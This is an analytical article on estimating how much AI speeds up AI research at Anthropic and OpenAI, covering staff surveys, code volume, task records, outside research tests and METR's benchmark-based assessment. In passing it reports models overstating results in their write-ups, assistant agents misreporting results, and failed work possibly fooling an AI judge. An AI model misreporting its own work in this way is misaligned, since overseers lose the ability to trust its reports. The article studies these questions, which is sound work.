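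Under Greenblatt's formula, if two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, Anthropic would have to assume an exponent of about 0.25 for a 40x speed-up to double overall progress. If algorithms account for just half of progress, an exponent of 0.3 also works. In either case, a 4x staff speed-up makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic argues that promising ideas need computing power for large-scale tests, and that extra research effort brings diminishing returns, which the formula leaves out. But it hasn't published the numbers behind its estimate, so outsiders can't check them.

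Greenblatt suggested another explanation, that Anthropic may have meant only that it expects progress to double when staff answer 40x in its survey. If an answer of 4x corresponds to a serial acceleration of 1.55x, an answer of 40x might also correspond to a serial acceleration much lower than 40x.

Greenblatt also criticized Anthropic's argument in the Mythos Preview card that any AI speed-up in building the model came from older models, and so would not show that Mythos Preview itself was dangerous. He thought this was backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

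The same formula applies to Amodei's estimate if "total factor speed up" means overall progress. With the exponent at 0.55, a 15% to 20% speed-up corresponds to a staff speed of about 1.45x to 1.6x, while the survey's median of 2x would imply overall progress 31% faster. Converting the figures removes most of the gap between 100% and 15–20%, but the staff's answer is still higher. If Amodei was instead describing staff productivity, the conversion doesn't apply and the full gap remains.

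### Eight times as much code

Counting code doesn't rely on people's impressions. It also avoids the winner's curse, because the count covers all merged code rather than a selection of impressive projects. However, it is hard to tell how much the extra code is worth.

Anthropic gives two different baselines for its eightfold increase. The essay's introduction compares the average engineer's output with 2021–2025, and a later passage compares the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The first comparison would imply a larger increase, because its baseline includes 2025, when output had already begun to climb. Kwa uses 2021–2024, when output per engineer was steady.

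Kwa's basic estimate of about 2.8x, the square root of 8, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was then and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

Kwa shows that, once the eightfold increase is known, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments.

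| How well code can replace other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Very well | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

In all three rows, researchers produce eight times as much code. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers move most of their time out of coding, so only an enormous speed-up could explain the increase. That speed-up also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a very good replacement, researchers now code almost all the time, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the increase.

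The result is far more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa says this share is uncertain but assumes it is half throughout. At 30%, the basic estimate falls to 1.9x, and at 70% it rises to 4.3x. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers used to spend their time.

AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Adjusting for verbosity lowers it more. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4x and the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

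Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a one-time switch from concise human code to wordier AI code can't explain the later growth. This argument is weaker if people stopped reading the code as the volume grew, since AI code could then have become wordier without anyone objecting.

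Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, disagrees with the conclusion. He estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5x than 8x if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value. For that increase, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess. Rush also questions how much anyone should conclude from a single metric.

Much of the new code may be for products such as Claude Code, which can be valuable to Anthropic without speeding up research. People may also write more code because it has become fun, even when another task would help more. The count is per active contributor, meaning anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If people who coded only occasionally have stopped, the average rises even though nobody works faster. Kwa considers this possible but unlikely.

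Other assumptions lower the estimate. If AI also makes everything other than coding 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Weighing all this, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5x from coding agents alone and considers anything below 2x unlikely.

In Greenblatt's formula, staff working 2.5 times as fast make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa compares Anthropic's threshold with algorithmic progress alone, which doubles when staff work about 3.5 times as fast. If the gains from larger training runs also count, doubling progress requires staff to work 5.3 times as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026. If that is right, either the staff had become much faster since the spring or labor matters more than an exponent of 0.55 implies.

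## OpenAI's task records and outside tests on unseen research questions

Surveys depend on what staff remember about their work. A company can also score every task its researchers give to an AI agent.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Even if the story is accurate, readers can't tell from it how many tasks the model attempted in total. A full record of tasks would include that number, because it would list failures as well as successes.

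AI-written papers raise the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues explain that a developer can submit many of them for peer review and report only the acceptances. Reviewers' decisions are noisy enough for this to work. The machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers and found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

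### How OpenAI scored its tasks

OpenAI's September 2026 report covers most of the coding agents' work for its research organization. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

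OpenAI updated its method for the November report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

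These figures leave out successes that needed human help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents finished 35% of such tasks alone and at least another 35% with help. This is only a rough guess because the two reports used different methods. A researcher who corrects an agent once may still save most of a day.

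The AI judge can make mistakes too. If it passes every success but also one failure in ten, the true success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks would be 14% in March and 40% in October, a slightly larger improvement than reported. But if newer models describe failed work more convincingly, the judge may pass a larger share of failures than it used to, and some of the apparent improvement would not be real.

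### The changing choice of tasks

Scoring every task stops a company from reporting only its successes, but researchers still choose which tasks to give agents. As they learn what agents are good at, they may stop giving them other tasks. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed during the year, so the higher success rate could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

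Suppose researchers delegate 500 tasks a month to agents, each two to four hours long. In both March and October, the agents succeed at 60% of the monitoring tasks and 10% of the coding tasks.

| | Monitoring tasks | Successes | Coding tasks | Successes | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 130 | 78 | 370 | 37 | 23% |
| October | 360 | 216 | 140 | 14 | 46% |

The overall rate doubles even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. If they had become five percentage points worse at both, the rate would still have risen to 41%.

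A change in the mix of tasks raises the overall success rate by the gap between the two kinds' success rates multiplied by the change in the share of easier tasks, which here is 50 points times 0.46, or 23 points. With a gap of 54 points, as OpenAI found between monitoring and serving code, about 43% of all tasks would have to move from the harder kind to the easier kind within seven months to explain the whole rise. That is a large shift, so better models probably account for part of the rise. But researchers can also become choosier within one kind of work, for example by delegating only code that comes with good tests, and separate rates for each kind of work wouldn't reveal that.

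The mix can also shift toward harder work as people come to trust the agents. Suppose researchers move from October's mix in the table to March's, while the agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on monitoring and from 10% to 30% on coding. The overall success rate falls from 46% to 43%, although the agents have improved by 20 points on both kinds of work.

Some evidence points to a shift in this direction. OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through individual accounts. The share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ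 greatly in difficulty.

An analyst can separate the agents' improvement from changes in the mix of tasks by applying each month's success rates to one fixed mix. In the example where the work gets harder, the overall success rate rises from 46% to 66% if the original mix is kept. A company could also give each new model the same set of old tasks, much as METR asked everyone in its pilot to speed up the same script.

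Work that nobody delegates is missing from the record. OpenAI classified its agents' output using a taxonomy of AI research from the research group Epoch AI, with six categories and over sixty tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. If researchers delegate a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents succeed at 46% of those, agents complete about 15% of all tasks of that length.

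Anthropic has published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index comes closer to covering all the work, though Claude supplied some of the ratings.

### Activity and results

Most of OpenAI's other figures measure activity.

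| Measure | Latest figure | Other reasons it could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day | Agents that fail and start again |
| Median value of agent use, at list prices | $2,400 per researcher per day | More expensive models |
| Code written | Rising during 2026 | More lines for the same purpose |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest on record in August | More computing power |

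OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that its computing power has also grown significantly. The median value of agent use rose 62% from September to October. OpenAI attributes such increases partly to costlier models and to changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

Activity can also hold steady while research suffers. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power researchers allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. The total hardly changed because they moved work to other models, so the total alone would not have shown the disruption.

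Success rates are closer to results, but they don't measure uplift directly. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to an AI, each of which would take them three hours. They spend 20 minutes per task on instructions and checking, and do the failed ones by hand. If the AI succeeds at 23% of the tasks, they need 264 hours instead of 300, so they are 1.13 times as fast on these tasks. If it succeeds at 46%, they need 195 hours and are 1.54 times as fast. Doubling the success rate roughly quadruples the gain in speed, because the time spent on instructions and checking stays the same.

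OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents achieves as much as the whole team without them, the agents are equivalent to multiplying headcount by 1.67. Serial labor acceleration should be lower, because making people faster by a given factor helps more than increasing headcount by the same factor. The answer about computing power implies a serial acceleration of about 1.34x under Greenblatt's formula with an exponent of 0.55.

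These figures are small compared with an elevenfold rise in the agents' running time. They may be too low, since people could be reluctant to give up colleagues even in a hypothetical question. Some may also have imagined going back to older agents rather than working without AI.

In OpenAI's interviews, researchers attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticized the agents' research judgment.

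### A training method the models had not seen

Two outside groups have tested whether agents can do original AI research by themselves. In Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, a model has to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that it has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch AI scored them by the share of SDPO's improvement over the original training method that they matched. For example, if the original method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have matched 15% of the improvement.

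GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026). Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a list of AI contributions based on those write-ups would be inflated even if it covered every project.

The 2% may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and staff may have access to a version without those limits.

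Two newer models did better in Epoch AI's test but did not fully solve the task either. They already knew about SDPO, so it's unclear how much of their improvement came from better research and how much from memory. To test newer models fairly, Epoch AI would need a human method too recent for them to know.

The test also compares every AI attempt with a human success. Epoch AI chose SDPO from a published paper, but people trying to invent a training method often fail or find one that shows little benefit when retested. Suppose one human attempt in ten produces something as good as SDPO. An AI as capable as those people would fail this test nine times out of ten. Epoch AI could find out what a typical researcher achieves by giving several people the same problem, time and money.

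### Two unpublished papers

In Epoch AI's test, an agent could measure whether its method had improved the score. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions without such a score, taken from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data fed to a model have changed in character.

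The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. They later graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so most of these AI researchers had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

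The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after weak experiments on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

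Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. Both could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have gone back to a better idea.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results. Assistant agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught the error each time. The agents' main mistake was giving up on ideas too early. A laboratory that trusted their negative results might never look at those ideas again, and this loss would not appear in any list of AI contributions.

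To check whether the model or its software had caused the earlier failure, the team gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and like the earlier agent made no original contribution.

### Three questions and no human direction

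Both groups chose their questions before the agents started and reported how each attempt turned out, so neither could report only the successes. But together they covered only three research questions. Agents with an even chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures are consistent with any success rate up to about 78%. The reviews are more informative than the count, because neither paper came close to acceptance and both had similar faults.

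The reviewers knew they were grading papers written by AI, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews, along with the agents' logs for the paper that has since become public, so others can check their judgment.

The lack of human direction matters more for an estimate of uplift, because neither test measured how much time agents save a person who directs them. Inside a company, a researcher who saw the first bad review could have told the agent to get a better dataset and return to its best idea. Suppose engineering takes half the working time on a project, and an agent does all of it without using any of the researcher's time. The researcher then finishes in half the time, an uplift of 2x, even though the agent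 alone would have produced a paper that reviewers reject.

Companies may also need less open-ended research than universities do. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on it and how much depends on improving well-defined scores, a task at which agents have done far better.

The models in these tests are out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Those tasks differ from inventing a training method, so they can't show whether the newest models would still fail the earlier tests. The two-paper study's team plans to repeat such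 evaluations regularly, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

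## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Surveys, code counts and task records describe the work that goes into building better models. Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve. A new model's abilities reflect everything the company did to build it, including routine fixes that nobody mentioned and training methods that it keeps secret. Time wasted on bad ideas also counts, because it delays the next model. Nobody has to choose which contributions to include, so there is no need to correct for reporting only the successes. But this measure doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to AI.

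METR measured this total at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The scores included those of unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

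### One number per model

Most of what METR could publish concerns AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

The constant k sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Analysts fit C, D and k to all the scores at once, which lets them compare models tested on different benchmarks. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and k = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 should score 73%, and a model at 190 should score 98%. Above a capability of 190, the benchmark hardly distinguishes between models.

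The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 180 isn't 20% better than one at 150. Rates of improvement are easier to compare. METR compared the trend in scores before October 2025 with the trend since:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

In METR's main analysis, the rate of progress after the break was 1.9 times the rate before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. Anthropic's models therefore gained roughly as much in one year as they previously had in two.

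METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

### Benchmarks, models and dates

Nobody chose impressive contributions for this estimate, but somebody still had to choose the benchmarks, the models and the date of the break.

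The index also needs an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks varies within a benchmark. On the invented benchmark, a rise from 90% to 95% is worth 7.5 points. If difficulty follows a normal distribution instead, scaled so that the step from 50% to 73% is still worth 10 points, the same rise is worth 5.9. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under different assumptions of this kind, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about these assumptions.

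The version of the index matters too. In December, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4. A commenter on a thread by Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that the system card listed 177.1 for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, and suggested that the weighting might differ. At 29 points a year, the 2.3-point difference equals almost a month of progress.

Outsiders usually see only released models. The December post also mentioned an internal model at 186.3, about three months ahead of Fable 5.2 at the current pace. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so released and unreleased models share one timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build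 better AI systems. With public models alone, he says, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

A single jump can look like acceleration at first. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year throughout, except for one extra 8-point jump halfway through the year after the supposed break. If the company finishes a model every two months, a straight line fitted to that year's scores rises by 25 points a year, which gives a slope ratio of 1.7. After another year without a jump, the ratio falls to 1.3. Newer models are therefore the best test of whether the pace really changed, and METR thought Anthropic's newer models made a lasting change more plausible.

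There could also have been both a jump and a change in slope. By dprkay's estimate, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, the ratio is 1.69.

METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers, and the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is catching up. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons between companies misleading.

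| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Before adding the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos Preview as well as a new slope | 1.63 or 1.69 |

Every figure in the table is above 1, but all of these analyses reuse many of the same scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent analyses would be.

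### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it cut most of the most informative evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR could list what was removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions tend to remove evidence that would be useful to a competitor. A method that greatly speeds up training is more useful to a rival than one that barely works, so the published evidence for acceleration is probably weaker than the evidence METR saw. Mowshowitz reads the report this way. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so we can't assume that it proves acceleration.

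Unlike the missing antidepressant trials, the redacted evidence was seen and used by METR's staff, so removing it from the public report did not bias their estimate. Readers can't check how they weighed it, however. Evidence that METR never received is more of a problem. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

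### AI's share of the acceleration

METR is confident that Anthropic's computing power for training did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the steeper slope. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup over having no AI at all should be slightly higher, because researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025.

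The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

In April, Anthropic had looked at the same kind of trend and credited Mythos Preview's gains to human research. When a slope ratio depends on one new model, it can change a lot with where the trend is split. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and then releases one that is 10 points better. The slope doubles if the trend is split at the model just before the jump, but rises only 1.5 times if it is split one model earlier. By October, METR had data from several later models, so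 it could be more confident that the slope had changed. Those data didn't similarly improve its evidence about the cause, because additional scores don't show who or what produced the gains.

The April assessment and METR's could both be right if human research produced the leap to Mythos Preview and the models then helped sustain the pace of progress.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Anthropic described in the April card as compressing two years of progress into one. The version that took effect in July has two conditions, as Cotra sets out. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than faster growth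 in computing power or other inputs.

The baseline in that definition is stricter than METR's. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic. If the company's fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, METR's 1.9x would be about 1.6x by the policy's standard. Cotra still thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

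METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

METR had also read the private version of that report, which was less definite than the public version about the speed-up being below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

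The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2. If the indicator's value of 1.97 had a standard error of just 0.3, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Readers of the public statement had no reason to think the chance was that high.

### Working back to staff speed

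If AI roughly doubles overall progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, estimates how much more.

Her first steps resemble Greenblatt's conversion formula in reverse. If computing power for training grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of staff speed, so staff must work 4 to 9 times as fast.

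Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and new computers used to make up for this, but faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of people grows about as slowly as before. AI therefore has to make up for more each month. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the serial labor acceleration must be about 10x.

This last step can be large. Suppose ideas become 20% harder to find in a normal year. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as usual, the required staff speed rises from about 6x at the start to about 11x a year later. If ideas instead become 50% harder to find in a normal year, the required speed rises to 21x.

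Cotra says her figure lines up "surprisingly well" with what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji, and their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold.

The two figures come from different kinds of data, and errors in an emoji poll don't affect benchmark scores, so to that extent their agreement is independent evidence. But it is a weak test, because the calculation could have agreed with almost any large number. The table applies Cotra's method to the range of accelerations that METR considered unsurprising. The assumptions are that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, that two thirds of progress normally comes from algorithms, and that ideas become 20% harder to find in a normal year.

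| Acceleration | Part due to AI | Staff speed needed at the start | Staff speed needed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 2.2x | 2.6x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 4.8x | 7.5x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 12x | 28x |

A poll average of 4x or 25x would also have fallen within the last column's range.

The timing doesn't quite match either. A model finished in October depends heavily on research done months earlier with weaker AI, whereas Anthropic's staff reported about 4x in a survey in March. The survey also asked people about their own work with the newest model, while Cotra's calculation concerns the whole company. METR treated the survey as very loose evidence. It had interviewed some of the same staff, who knew how well the new models were doing when they responded.

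Kwa's estimate from the volume of merged code is more independent, since it uses neither opinions nor benchmark scores. But his estimate of 2.5x was for coding agents alone in the spring, so it can't confirm a figure of 10x in October.

### Forecasts that were too low

Many careful people had expected much less acceleration than METR found. METR's central estimates imply that AI raised the pace of progress to about 1.8x. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's forecast was right if the true figure was 1.3x, which METR didn't rule out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, came closer with an estimate of at least 1.5x.

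Doubts about self-reports were a major reason for this. In the LessWrong thread *wunan's Shortform*, one participant rejected the 2x figure that heavy users at Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In April, Redwood Research called a 4x serial acceleration very unlikely.

Greenblatt's conversion formula turns the March survey's undiscounted 4x into overall progress of about 1.76x, close to the 1.8x that METR's estimates imply for AI. Dividing the 4x by 1.49, the error in METR's early-2025 trial, gives 1.5x. Replacing it with Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for staff speed gives 1.2x, so the largest discount produced the result furthest from METR's figure. This doesn't show that the survey is accurate, since the same formula turns October's 12x into overall progress of 2.9x, well above METR's central figure.

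Discounting a reported speed-up too heavily can leave a safety team with too little time. Suppose the team must finish its safeguards before models gain another 30 points on AECI. If it discounts the reported speed-up to 1.2x, it expects models to gain 18 points a year and plans for 20 months. If they gain 29 points a year instead, the team has just over 12 months, and its safeguards arrive more than seven months late. A team that makes the opposite mistake finishes more than seven months early, having rushed its work or taken people from other projects. Which mistake is worse depends on what the safeguards are for, but a forecaster who always rounds down accepts the first without comparing the two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

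### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Anthropic's acceleration may have been an ordinary improvement in training that arrived late. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that the industry's best scores on Epoch AI's public index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models drove that change, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited the change to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough to cause it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

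This would explain why the ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, and why the recent trend looks fairly straight. Between March and October, the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about 4x to 12x. If AI were driving most of the acceleration, one might expect the trend to have steepened. For METR's account to hold, the other causes must have faded at about the rate that AI's help grew. That is possible, and dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for preferring AI as the explanation.

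Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report named it as one of the main factors, and another favored a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. The benchmarks could also be misleading. Scores on many of them are close to the maximum, where small differences in score translate into large differences in capability, and dprkay suggests that benchmark designers and model developers react to one another in ways that affect the trend. METR is uncertain how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to other work.

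Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers should show a speed-up similar to Anthropic's because their models are nearly as good. Yet according to the post, experiments per researcher at OpenAI have leveled off while AI use has risen sharply. This is a fair objection, but computing power can limit the number of experiments even when the experiments get better.

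OpenAI's pretraining loss, however, has been falling much faster since early 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss measures how well a model compresses text before the reinforcement learning stage, so reasoning training can't account for a change in it. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once.

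Later models should help decide between these explanations. If Anthropic's gain came from adopting reasoning training late, its scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year, or rise more slowly. If the gain came mostly from AI's contribution to research, the scores should rise faster as the models get better, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. The internal model Anthropic mentioned in December was roughly on the existing trend, which fits either explanation.

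## A worked estimate of uplift from a list of claims

A laboratory can also use its own list of claimed AI contributions to estimate how much AI contributed to its progress. To correct the list, it checks a random sample of the claims and some projects that nobody reported.

### A log of every claim

Whenever somebody says that AI made a research contribution, the laboratory enters the claim in a log that day. The laboratory needs a definition of a contribution, or one team could enter a single improvement five times. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a usable definition: a unit of research work that a person or team answers for and that changes the company's products or beliefs. Under this definition, hundreds of agent runs with one purpose can count as one contribution, and a completed experiment counts even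 if it shows that an idea doesn't work.

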